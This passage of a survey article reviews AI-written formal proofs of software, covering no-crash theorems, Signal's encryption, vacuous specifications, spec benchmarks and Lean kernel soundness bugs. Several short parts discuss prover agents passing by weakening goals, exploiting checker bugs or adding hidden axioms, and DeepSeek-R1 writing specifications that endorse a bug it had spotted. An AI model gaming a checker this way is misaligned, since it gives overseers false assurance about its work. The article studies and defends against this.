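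A proof may get stuck because the program has a bug, because the agent has not found the right argument, or because it chose too weak a lemma, as in the Lean example. Running the test program on the 17 bytes can show whether there is a bug. If it overflows, the theorem is false and the code needs to be repaired. Adding the line `if (n > 16) return;` gives the proof the extra fact $n \le 16$, from which $i < 16$ follows.

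An agent can overlook a missing check when it reads code, but it cannot complete a valid proof that every write is safe if any write is unsafe. OpenNET reports that while working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and wrote patches for them. The bugs include errors in program logic and a buffer overflow (CVE-2026-56132) in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

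### What the no-crash theorems leave out

Anthropic and Theorem proved theorems for 239 entry points, each a single fuzz test, in 123 libraries. That is about two per library, while a large library can have hundreds of public functions. The proofs don't rule out bugs in functions that the fuzz tests never call, or bugs that appear only when functions are called in a different order from the one tested.

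The 64 MB limit excludes faults that need a larger input. For instance, the fuzz test above converts `size` to a 32-bit `int`, which causes no trouble below 64 MB, but a size of three billion would typically become negative.

The model of the computer is also simpler than a real one. According to EconoTimes, it covers a single-threaded program running on RISC-V with a fixed amount of memory and a modelled version of Linux. The program must also be statically linked, which means its file contains a copy of every library it uses. The theorem does not cover bugs that involve several threads, separately loaded libraries or misbehaving hardware.

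Where Claude patched a bug, the theorem for that entry point applies to the patched code, so users benefit only if the library's developers adopt the patch. The figure of 239 does not include targets that Claude could not prove. Anthropic is publishing specifications for such targets, along with proofs for the targets that needed no changes, so that others can check the results.

Proving that a library never crashes doesn't show that it works correctly, since a library that rejected every file would never crash either. Anthropic also tried to prove stronger properties. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the format's published standard.

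In another experiment, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust and proved it correct with Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The proof shows that the interpreter matches a formal description of Python, but that description could be wrong, so Anthropic also ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known edge cases.

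### The same approach on x86

Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors rather than RISC-V, and link them dynamically to glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The Anthropic binaries use a simpler C library called musl. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a project to close part of this gap. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 started the project in mid-September 2026, using frontier models under expert guidance.

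Even simple programs become complicated in this setting. A plain C program with glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before reaching its `main` function as one with musl on RISC-V. During start-up, glibc also selects versions of common functions that suit the processor. The RISC-V version of `strcmp`, which compares two strings, has 14 instructions with 4 branches, while the version that glibc selected on the Zellic machine has 316 with 45 jumps.

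By the end of October, Zellic had published a Lean proof about one statically linked program. The proof covers execution from the moment Linux starts the program until it exits, including memory allocation, input and output. The theorem states that every run that reaches `main` ends in a specified way.

The theorem allows the program to crash before it reaches `main`, although it limits what the program may do then. A program that always crashed at start-up could therefore satisfy it, but running the program once would reveal the problem. The proof also assumes one particular processor model and a kernel that never refuses a request for memory. Like the RISC-V proofs, it covers only one thread. Leip calls the release a research preview. It is better evidence that such proofs are possible on x86 than that they require few resources there.

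### Signal's encryption in machine code

A messaging app that never crashes could still send its users' secrets to an attacker. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that protects messages in the Signal app.

The protocol has two main parts. PQXDH is the handshake, in which two people's devices agree on a secret key before their first message. It combines a conventional method with one designed to resist quantum computers. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys as messages go back and forth. In simplified form, each new key comes from the old one and sometimes a fresh secret $s$:

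$$k_{i+1} = H(k_i) \qquad \text{or} \qquad k_{i+1} = H(k_i, s),$$

where $H$ is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If the app deletes each key after use, an attacker who steals $k_{i+1}$ cannot work back to $k_i$ and read earlier messages. This is forward secrecy. The thief can still compute later keys, but only until the devices mix in a fresh secret that the thief does not know. The recovery after that point is post-compromise security.

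A coding error can break these properties without affecting anything the user sees. If the code mixed in a constant instead of a fresh secret, messages would still arrive and decrypt correctly, so a test of message delivery would pass. A proof about the protocol's design would not reveal the error either, because the design is sound. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, their proofs are the first to connect such protocol guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

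Their system, AlphaProof Code, divides the work into four parts:

1. **Specification.** An agent writes the security properties in Lean under human guidance, and people approve the result.
2. **Machine model.** A formal semantics defines the effect of each instruction for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design found in most phones.
3. **Proof.** A team of agents searches for proofs without human help.
4. **Gatekeeping.** The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel verifies it against the approved specification.

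The last step prevents the prover agents from succeeding by changing the goal. It does not show that the goal was right, so people take part in the first step. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) adds that the agents flagged roughly 1% of the codebase for closer human review.

The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof in a four-week project. The proofs depend on the specifications and the machine model, about 26,000 lines that nobody has proved and that a reviewer has to trust. There are about 250 lines of proof for each of these lines.

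### What the Signal proofs establish

The proofs use two models of an attacker. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption is perfect, so the attacker can intercept, copy, combine and replay messages but cannot decrypt them without the right key. Such proofs are good at finding errors in how the parts of a protocol interact.

A computational proof is closer to reality. It treats messages as strings of bits and the attacker as any efficient algorithm, then limits the attacker's chance of success. For confidentiality, a typical statement is that an attacker who sees an encrypted message, and knows that it is one of two candidates, can hardly do better than a coin toss:

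$$\left|\Pr[\text{correct guess}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is tiny if the underlying ciphers and key-exchange methods are as hard to break as cryptographers believe. The proof assumes that they are. A mathematical breakthrough against one of the ciphers would leave the theorem true but make $\varepsilon$ too large for the theorem to be useful.

As EconoTimes explains, the computational proofs cover confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security against attackers with ordinary computers. A symbolic proof covers the secrecy of the handshake against an attacker who records messages today and decrypts them years later with a quantum computer. This result is narrower and uses a more idealised model.

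To test whether the theorems were strong enough to rule out real bugs, the team put two historical bugs back into test binaries. The agents then proved that each bug violated one of the symbolic security theorems. This is stronger evidence than a failed proof, which could just mean that the agents had given up. But the test covered only two bugs, both already known to the team, and did not cover the computational theorems.

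The verified binary is a small command-line program linked with libsignal, which sets up a session between two people and exchanges messages. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists several things the proof does not cover, including group chats, the Android and iOS apps, side-channel attacks and key generation. In a side-channel attack, someone learns a secret from physical traces such as how long a calculation takes. Key generation matters just as much, because if a device produced predictable keys, an attacker could read everything even though every theorem was true. WhatsApp uses the same protocol, but its software was not part of the work.

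The Signal proofs found no new flaws in the code they covered, but attempting a proof can also expose a design error before any code exists. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a Rocq proof about the rules of the Monad blockchain, which are meant to ensure that accounts can pay their fees. Within a few weeks, while the rules existed only as a document, the proof attempt exposed a mistake in how balances were checked. The team later proved that the C++ function for these checks matches the model used in the first proof. Without the second proof, the result would have applied only to the design.

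### What each result rests on

The projects differ mainly in what a user has to trust.

| | Anthropic and Theorem | AlphaProof Code | Zellic and V12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified program | 239 fuzz tests from 123 libraries | Command-line program using libsignal | One program linked with glibc |
| Main property | Normal exit for inputs under 64 MB | Secrecy and authenticity of one-to-one messages | Specified ending for runs that reach `main` |
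| Origin of the statement | Existing fuzz tests | Agent guided by people | Written for this program |
| Trusted machine model | RISC-V | AArch64 | 64-bit x86, one processor model |
| Main assumptions | Modelled Linux, one thread, fixed memory | Secure ciphers, sound key generation | Modelled Linux, one thread, no outside interference |
| Proof checker | Rocq | Lean | Lean |

None of the three depends on the correctness of the compiler or of the language model that wrote the proof. Errors in the statements and machine models are a greater risk. The Signal proofs rely on 26,000 trusted lines, about three times the length of seL4's C code, and an error in them could undermine the result without causing any proof to fail. As Leip points out, part of the work of reviewing them is needed only once. Reviewers can examine a model of AArch64 or x86 thoroughly and reuse it for many programs, but they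 need to review the statement about each program separately.

A theorem about a binary also applies only to that exact file. When developers release an update or compile the same source with different settings, the instructions change and the agents have to repair the proof. The effort needed for repairs matters as much as the effort needed for the first proof, because a library that changes every month needs its proof repaired every month.

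People have examined the checker more closely than any other part. The Lean presentation lists several independent kernels, written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and anyone can submit another. If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one of them has a bug.

Other trusted software receives less attention. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes fuzzing an implementation of zlib that had a correctness proof in Lean. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. The proof depended on the runtime being correct. Neither Signal's own code nor the C libraries in Anthropic's project use this runtime, so an attacker could not exploit the overflow there.

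## Proofs that pass without establishing what was intended

A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, an essay from the company Runtime Verification, point out that this leaves open whether the formal model matches the code and whether the specification states what people wanted. If a language model writes the formal model, the specification and the proof, it is possible that no person has considered either question.

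The doubling loop from the previous section shows how a formal model can differ from the code. Lean's natural numbers have no upper limit, while a 32-bit `y` in C overflows once `n` reaches $2^{30}$. The Lean proof is still valid, but it applies to a program with unbounded integers rather than to the C code.

For the specification, consider a function that should return the maximum of a list. *Verified but Vacuous*, a 2026 paper discussed below, uses this task as an illustration. In Dafny, a faulty version might look like this:

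```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, r: int) {
  r >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, r)
{
  r := 0;
}
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition, which describes the result the function must return. `MaxCorrect` only requires the result not to be negative. `Max` always returns 0, so Dafny accepts it, although the maximum of [5, 3, 7] is 7. A proper specification requires that the result is in the list and that no element is larger. The function could return 3 if only the first condition were required, or 1,000 if only the second were.

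A proof can also establish nothing because the theorem's assumptions can never hold. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a test of systems that translate informal mathematics into Lean. The input was a deliberately wrong step: if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$. The right answer is $9 \times 5 = 45$. The translation declared $x$ to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. The same thing happens when no input meets a program's precondition. A precondition that excludes only the troublesome inputs is harder to notice, and it hides bugs just as the over-strict harness would have hidden the one in the Android audio driver.

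### What an acceptance rate measures

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) divide "verified" into three levels: the verifier accepts the program, the proof is tied to a specification, and the specification is faithful to the requirement. To measure the second level, they check whether at least one postcondition refers to a predicate or function in a separate specification file.

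They applied this check to an existing design in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny verifies it, and a compiler translates it into Python. The language model was Claude Opus 4.7, and the tasks came from three sets of short programming problems.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by Dafny, share of all attempts | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
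| Has any postcondition, share of accepted programs | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Postcondition refers to the specification, share of accepted programs | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The prompt explains much of the gap between 99.1% and 1.9%. Its example program has no postcondition, but has a main function with a series of `expect` statements. These work like tests. Dafny assumes they hold during verification and checks them only when the program runs. The language model followed the example, so for most of the programs Dafny proved basic properties, such as that the program always finishes, and nothing general about the result. The experiment doesn't show how well Opus 4.7 writes specifications when asked to.

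The 1.9% also leaves out some useful specifications. A function that doubles its input could have the postcondition `r == 2 * x`, which is complete and correct but fails the check because it doesn't refer to anything in the specification file. The faulty `Max` above passes because it refers to `MaxCorrect`. The 5.3% is a safer figure, since a program without any postcondition has no proof that its result is right. Such a program can still be correct, and 92.6% of all the HumanEval attempts passed the basic tests.

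Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, VCG, which rejects any component whose postconditions do not refer to the specification. They translated the verified Dafny programs into Rust and ran them on tests the system had not seen. Of the fully verified programs, 124 of 1,080 (11.48%) failed on one set of problems and 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed on the other.

If a program satisfies a correct specification, it should pass correct tests. A test failure therefore suggests a weak specification like `MaxCorrect`, but it could also come from errors in the translation to Rust, the surrounding code or the tests. Vempaty and colleagues did not determine how many failures each of these caused.

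The remaining 1,316 programs in the second set passed the hidden tests, but only 535 (41%) also passed the benchmark's checks on the specification. Working code with an inadequate specification was more common than code that failed. An inadequate specification does no harm at first, but a later edit could introduce a bug that verification would miss.

### Running specifications on wrong answers

A direct way to find a weak postcondition is to check whether it accepts an answer known to be wrong. `MaxCorrect` accepts 0 as the maximum of [5, 3, 7], which exposes the fault without any proof. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) presents a large test based on this principle for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs.

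A search task illustrates the possible errors. Given a sorted list and a number, a function should return the number's first position, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is absent.

| Faulty specification | Test that exposes it | Effect on a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Each number must be larger than the one before | Rejects the valid list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | Passes, but does not cover lists with repeats |
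| Any list of the right length is valid | Accepts the unsorted list [3, 2, 3] | A correct program may fail |
| The position must always contain the number | Rejects −1 when searching for 24 | A correct program fails |
| Any position containing the number will do | Accepts position 3 for 20, which first occurs at 1 | A wrong program can pass |

People tend to notice the errors in the middle two rows, because somebody will ask why a correct program does not verify. With the errors in the first and last rows, the proof succeeds and the tool gives no warning.

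The benchmark has 581 harder problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site where participants try to break each other's programs by submitting inputs the programs might handle badly. If a program returns a wrong answer, Agarwal and colleagues use the input and answer to test the postcondition. These wrong answers are useful because they are often nearly right, since the programs had already passed the official tests.

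Verus specifications are logical formulas that normally cannot run. For each test, the evaluator first tries to prove that the specification accepts or rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the evaluator compiles the specification into Rust and runs it. A specification counts as correct only if it correctly accepts or rejects every test. Problems have over 200 tests on average.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote correct specifications for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three open-weight models managed 21.5–25.5%, often because their specifications did not compile. All six models date from early 2026 or before, and each had only $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. The evaluator also supports only part of Verus's specification language. At least one model succeeded on 86% of the problems, so a few of the remaining problems may have no solution that the evaluator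 can run.

Including wrong answers and invalid inputs in the tests lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 77% to 58%. The model could often solve problems that it had specified incorrectly. It wrote correct Python code for 153 of the 187 such problems that were suitable for a comparison with ordinary programming. When judging its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong.

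### Comparing specifications with a reference

Tests cover only some inputs. If a trusted specification already exists, a verifier can compare it with the generated one on all inputs. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, did this for 13,716 generated Verus programs covering 762 tasks. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the generated precondition and postcondition, and $P_0$ and $Q_0$ those of the reference. Verus tries to prove four implications:

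$$P_0 \Rightarrow P, \qquad Q \Rightarrow Q_0, \qquad P \Rightarrow P_0, \qquad Q_0 \Rightarrow Q.$$

The first two mean that the generated specification guarantees at least as much as the reference, because it covers every input that the reference covers and allows no additional results. The last two mean that it guarantees no more than the reference. If all four hold, the specifications are equivalent.

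One task is to return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The generated postcondition required the result to have the minimum length but didn't require it to come from the collection. Given [1, 2] and [3], a function could satisfy this postcondition by returning [9]. The implication $Q \Rightarrow Q_0$ therefore fails, but Verus still accepted the program.

Only 42.3% of the programs that Verus accepted passed all three checks: a check for empty specifications, a set of tests with known answers, and the comparison with the reference. The tests rejected 23.6% of the accepted programs. Of the programs that passed the tests, Verus proved 63.2% equivalent to the reference.

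Some of the other 36.8% may also be correct, because Verus may fail to prove a true implication and the reference itself may be wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 61 suspicious references and judged 36 of them probably defective. When they added a missing guarantee to one of them, 10 of the 11 generated specifications that had failed against it became equivalent to it. In most failed comparisons, Verus could not prove that the reference's guarantees were as strong as the generated specification's, so some of these specifications may be better than the references.

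### Specifications that repeat the bug

A language model often has to write a specification for existing code without a separate description of what the code should do. If the code has a bug, the specification may describe the buggy behaviour as correct. Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025) studied this in *Seeking Specifications*, using DeepSeek-R1 and 50 short C programs. They planted a subtle bug in each program and had the model write specifications three times.

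One program checks whether a string is a palindrome, meaning that it reads the same in both directions. In simplified form, the buggy version is:

```c
int left = 0;
int right = strlen(str);          /* should be strlen(str) - 1 */
while (left < right) {
    if (str[left] != str[right])
        return 0;
    left = left + 1;
    right = right - 1;
}
return 1;
```

For "aba", `right` starts at 3, but the letters are at positions 0 to 2. Position 3 contains the zero byte that ends every C string. The first comparison therefore always fails, and the function rejects every non-empty string.

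DeepSeek-R1 identified this bug in its reasoning but treated its task as annotating the code as given, and wrote a specification that did not match the function's purpose. A verifier could prove the buggy code correct against such a specification.

The model detected the planted bug in 110 of 150 runs (73%) without being told to look for bugs. Its detection rate was lowest on complex, well-known algorithms, at 9 of 30. Replacing the function names with neutral ones made little difference. Every reasoning trace that Granberry and colleagues examined included a statement that the model would follow the code rather than the apparent intention.

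When the prompt warned that the code might contain bugs and asked for the intended behaviour, the specifications came closer to describing that behaviour. The verifier would then fail on the buggy code, as it should. Granberry and colleagues describe this change to the prompt but do not count how often it worked, and a newer model might behave differently by default.

When the prompt also included the output of Eva, the analyser that Evident uses, the model wrote more preconditions. For `store`, a warning about a possible overflow might lead the model to require `n` ≤ 16, which would hide the fault unless somebody also verifies the callers.

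### Reading the definitions and statements

Without a reference or a set of known answers, a person has to read the specification. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the mathematician Rahul Dalal, describes what this involved for VEIL, a cryptographic method from the company Succinct. VEIL's correctness rests on about 30 pages of new mathematics. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 wrote definitions, theorem statements and proofs in Lean.

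The proofs needed little supervision. People spent most of their effort reviewing the definitions and statements, over dozens of rounds. Claude repeatedly confused "for every A there is a B" with "there is a B that works for every A". These differ in the same way that having a key for every lock differs from having one key that opens them all. Claude also defined attackers who knew less than real ones would, which made the security theorems too weak.

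Dalal advises writing this part by hand and using the language model only for proofs. The whole project took one to two times as long as writing the paper, compared with about ten times for many earlier formalisations. It also revealed an error in the paper, which claimed a slightly stronger privacy property for one protocol than the protocol had. Dalal never caught Claude adding hidden axioms or taking similar shortcuts.

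Reviewers also have to look for statements that switch off part of the verification. In Verus, `assume` makes the verifier accept a condition without proof. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026), a case study of several related Rust programs, found that such statements can hide a weakened specification while Verus still reports success. A text search finds every `assume`, but a person has to decide whether each one is justified.

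Review is slow even for specialists. For *KaPilot* (2026), a system that generates specifications for the Rust model checker Kani, two of its developers with five years' experience each spent over 30 hours in total grading the output. A short statement can also depend on a lot of other material. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) cites a theorem about finite simple groups whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

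Some errors in a statement are harmless because they make it impossible to prove. The Xena post shows a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that accidentally allows the numbers to be zero. This version is false, since $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so nobody can prove it and the mistake is discovered. Reviewers should therefore focus on errors that make a theorem easier to prove, such as a missing condition on the result or an extra assumption.

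### Formal models of real systems

Even when a specification is right, the formal model can differ from the program. This risk is high for distributed systems, where several computers exchange messages, because people usually analyse a simplified model of the system. These models are often written in TLA+, and they list the system's variables, their starting values and the actions that can change them. A model checker explores the states that these actions can reach.

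*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of eleven real systems, from simple operating-system locks to Etcd and ZooKeeper, which coordinate groups of servers. A language model receives a system's source code and has to write a TLA+ model of it. The benchmark measures whether the TLA+ model has valid syntax, runs, conforms to the real system, and satisfies a list of required properties.

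To measure conformance, the benchmark records what the real system does. It splits the recording into single steps, each consisting of the state before, the action and the state after. The model checker then tests whether the TLA+ model allows each step.

The team reported newer results in SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*. Leading language models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on the required properties. When the team asked Claude for a model of Etcd, which uses the Raft protocol, the answer had valid syntax and ran without errors, but it was essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper, with little specific to Etcd.

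A model of ZooKeeper by Claude Sonnet contained two instructive mistakes. ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader by exchanging votes, and each server stores the latest vote from every other server. Suppose server 2 votes for A and then changes its vote to B:

| | After the first vote | After the second vote |
|---|---|---|
| ZooKeeper's code | 2 → A | 2 → B |
| The TLA+ model | 2 → A | 2 → A and 2 → B |

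When a new vote arrives, ZooKeeper's code overwrites the old one, but the model keeps both, so it can reach states that ZooKeeper never enters. The model also wrongly ignores messages from a newer election round, whereas ZooKeeper's code updates its own round number and then processes the message. As a result, the model leaves out states that ZooKeeper reaches in every election.

Extra states in a model mostly cause false alarms, which someone can investigate. Missing states can hide a fault, because the model checker never examines them and may report that every required property holds.

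The 46% average comes from language models working without an agent's tools. Specula, a specialised TLA+ agent also built by the SysMoBench team, does better, getting full marks for conformance and required properties on the current tasks. But full marks for conformance mean that the TLA+ model allows every recorded step, and the recordings are incomplete. In one run, they contained no examples of a certain lock operation, so the benchmark could not assess that part of the model.

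Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the code mechanically wherever possible. Somebody defines what each construct in the programming language does and writes a translation rule for it. If every rule is correct, then by induction the translation of a whole program is correct, as the developers of the CompCert compiler proved for theirs. Correcting an error in a rule fixes the translation of every program that uses that rule, whereas a language model may make different mistakes in each translation. The Anthropic and DeepMind proofs avoid translating source code by starting from the compiled program.

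Differential fuzzing is an easier way to check formal models that can run. It runs the model and the program on the same inputs and compares the results. For the doubling loop, half of all non-negative 32-bit values of `n` are at least $2^{30}$, so a few random inputs would probably expose the overflow. Fuzzing can miss rarer differences, and agreement on millions of inputs doesn't prove that the model and the program are equivalent.

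A mechanical translation of a distributed system's code may be too detailed to be useful for checking the system's design. Engineers can then write a simpler model by hand, but they need a separate argument that it covers everything relevant that the code does. Category Labs' second proof is an example of such an argument, linking its C++ function to the model of the blockchain's rules.

### Bugs in the proof checker

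The checker itself can also be wrong. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive integer $N$ if it is even, or replacing it with $3N + 1$ if it is odd, always leads to 1. The proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

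Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains the cause in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean users can define data types with parameters that the types' contents never mention. In certain nested definitions, the kernel built a helper type without these parameters and so never checked them. Someone could put an invalid expression in one of these parameters and make the kernel accept a proof of "false", from which every other statement follows.

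On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz proof to a small example and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix an hour later. Nanoda did not have this bug, but the version Kumar used had an unrelated one, which nanoda's developer had fixed about a week before the report. The false proof exploited both bugs by using an expression that Lean's kernel never checked and the old nanoda accepted. De Moura concludes that independent checkers still help, because the false proof needed two different bugs, but that users must keep them up to date.

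Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, is less convinced of the value of independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case where one caught an invalid proof that the main kernel had accepted. He argues that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel, partly because they store complete proofs for later checking. In the older design used by Isabelle's family, only a small set of trusted functions can create a theorem, so the system does not need to store proofs. Paulson adds that Isabelle has also had bugs that let it accept invalid proofs.

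The Collatz bug was one of several in Lean. Six days before it was fixed, Lean's developers repaired another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a fault in Lean's text-handling code, outside the kernel, that made a nonsensical proof appear checked. De Moura said of the Collatz bug, "This is going to keep happening" (quoted on the security site Openwall, 2026).

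An ordinary proof is unlikely to trigger the Collatz bug, because Lean normally catches the invalid expression before it reaches the kernel. An attacker has to write a program that sends the definition to the kernel directly. The risk is greater when an AI agent searches for anything the checker will accept. The bug even worked against comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

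The longer-term fix came in October, when users became able to recheck a project with the official kernel and four others by running one command (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of the new kernels, con-leche, is written in Lean and cannot accept a contradiction, which Claude proved under close supervision. Con-leche checks Lean's entire mathematics library in about 100 seconds.

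The official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that standard set theory is consistent. An error in Lean's compiler or runtime could also make con-leche work incorrectly. To guard against this, the developers translated con-leche into Rust and proved that the Rust version follows the same checking algorithm. The same compiler error is very unlikely to occur in both languages.

With several kernels available, an undetected kernel bug is a much smaller risk than a bad specification. Rechecking a proof takes little effort and no human judgement. But all five kernels would accept a correct proof that `Max` returns a non-negative number, because the statement is true.

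### How much of the problem engineering can solve

Tolmach and Klaus wrote their essay after Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, posted about an experiment. He had used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software kits in Lean and sometimes TLA+, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Some readers concluded that anyone could now verify software with a prompt, but others replied that nobody knew what such proofs verified.

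The optimists have good evidence that AI has made proofs easy to produce and that formalising code finds real bugs. Developers can find bugs even with an imperfect formal model, because they can confirm each suspected bug in the program itself. Specula's results and Dalal's experience suggest that language models can also help with formal models and specifications, although Dalal still had to correct many definitions.

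Tolmach and Klaus call the backlash "half right". They think the sceptics' complaint is fair when applied to formal models and specifications that nobody has reviewed, but not when applied to formal verification itself. They regard the remaining difficulties as engineering problems. For instance, before proving a shared queue correct, engineers must decide whether items have to leave in the order they arrived and what happens if memory runs out. Tolmach and Klaus cite seL4 to show that careful work of this kind succeeds. Runtime Verification sells such work, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but seL4 and CompCert support it.

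Keles is also optimistic about formal verification but expects less of the problem to go away. Even proofs about compiled code depend on large models of the processor and of Linux. Review is another concern. Researchers examined seL4 and CompCert for years and built other systems on them, and still found bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, far more than reviewers could examine in the same way.

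Keles also doubts that every part of a program has a correctness property to prove. A database has a clear task that engineers can define mathematically, but a user interface depends largely on taste and user expectations. Even with better translation tools, a proof could cover some of the interface's properties but not whether it is right as a whole.

Keles disagrees with Tolmach and Klaus less than the argument online suggests. None of them disputes that AI can produce valid proofs, and they all want people to state what a proof assumes. They differ mainly on how much of the problem better tools and careful specification can solve. The record supports Tolmach and Klaus for cryptographic libraries and compilers, but Keles has the stronger case for software whose requirements nobody can state precisely.

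Keles proposes that people stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and name the verified properties instead. In the example at the start of this section, replacing the reassuring "Dafny verified `Max`" with "Dafny verified that `Max` never returns a negative number" makes the missing requirement obvious.

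## How much the combination adds over a language model alone

Many of the combined systems described so far beat a formal tool working alone, and many beat a language model prompted only once. A team that already has a strong coding agent cannot decide from these results whether to add a formal tool. It needs a comparison of the same model with and without the tool.

### What a fair comparison needs

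Both sides have to use the same model, since a newer model can change the results more than any tool does. They also need the same budget. Suppose a program contains 50 faults, and an agent that spends $100 reading the code has a 20% chance of finding each one. It finds about 10. With $400 it can read the code four times, and its chance of finding each fault rises to

$$1 - 0.8^4 \approx 59\%,$$

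which gives about 30 faults. If a combined system spends $400 and also finds 30, it adds nothing, but it appears to triple the result of the $100 agent. In practice, repeated readings tend to miss the same faults, so extra money buys less than this calculation suggests.

The rule for confirming a finding can distort the result just as much. Suppose the combined system and the agent each spend $400, find 30 real faults and raise 20 false alarms, and 24 of each one's real faults crash the program. If the researchers count every report from the combined system but only crashes from the agent, the combined system seems to find about twice as many faults, 50 against 24.

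| Conditions | Agent alone | Combined system |
|---|---|---|
| Same budget, same confirmation | 30 | 30 |
| $100 for the agent, $400 for the combined system | 10 | 30 |
| Only crashes count for the agent, every report for the combined system | 24 | 50 |

The faults should also be newer than the model's training data, because a model may recall a fault from that data instead of finding it. To show which part of a combined system helps, an ablation has to remove one part at a time and reallocate the money saved to the remaining parts. Few comparisons meet all these conditions. For example, the agent that SAILOR outperformed used a different model from SAILOR and had no externally set stopping point.

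### Anthropic's test on logic bugs

In December 2026, Anthropic published a comparison that meets several of them. It concerns logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it should follow, often without crashing. For instance, a programmer might add the line `if (n > 16) n = 16;` to `store`. The function can no longer overflow, but it silently cuts off longer messages. This is a bug if the callers expect the whole message, but the developers may never have written down whether they do.

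*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 applied four methods to 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, three in the compression library zstd and one in Brotli, another compression library. Each method had three runs per bug, and in each run the model received the code from before the fix and could submit up to 1,000 inputs. A bug counted as found if one of these inputs made the faulty and repaired versions behave differently. In the blind trials, the model had to work out from the code which rule the bug broke, while in the informed trials the researchers supplied the rule.

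| Method | What the model does | Found blind, of 21 | Found informed, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | Reads the code and looks for flaws | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | Argues that the code is correct and follows up each step that fails | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | Directs a symbolic execution engine | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | Writes checks for a fuzzer to break | 0 | 1 |

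Code review and informal proofs, which use no formal tool, did far better than the two methods that use one to check the model's ideas. The model found even the 13 bugs in the symbolic execution row by reading the code, and the engine confirmed only two of them.

One reason is that a fuzzer or solver needs a condition that separates right from wrong behaviour. AddressSanitizer supplies one for memory errors in any program, but no condition marks the shortened message in `store` as wrong until somebody states that the function must copy everything or report an error. A model that can infer this rule from the code may already be able to find the bug without a fuzzer or solver.

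Fuzzing found only one bug even in the informed trials, so the missing rule is not the only reason it missed bugs. A fuzzer also has to produce an input that breaks the rule, which for a database might be one particular sequence of valid commands.

Supplying the rule made far more difference than choosing between the two best methods. With the rule, code review found 20 bugs instead of 11, and informal proofs found 21 instead of 8. The hard part was evidently working out what the program should do, which is also the hard part of writing a specification.

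The test included only 21 bugs, so the difference between 11 and 8 could be due to chance. The methods had equal numbers of runs, but not necessarily equal spending. The scores also measure only recall. A run succeeded if one of as many as 1,000 inputs worked, so the scores don't show the false-alarm rate or how much time a developer would waste on wrong reports.

Claude also found new bugs in current software. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, describes several of them:

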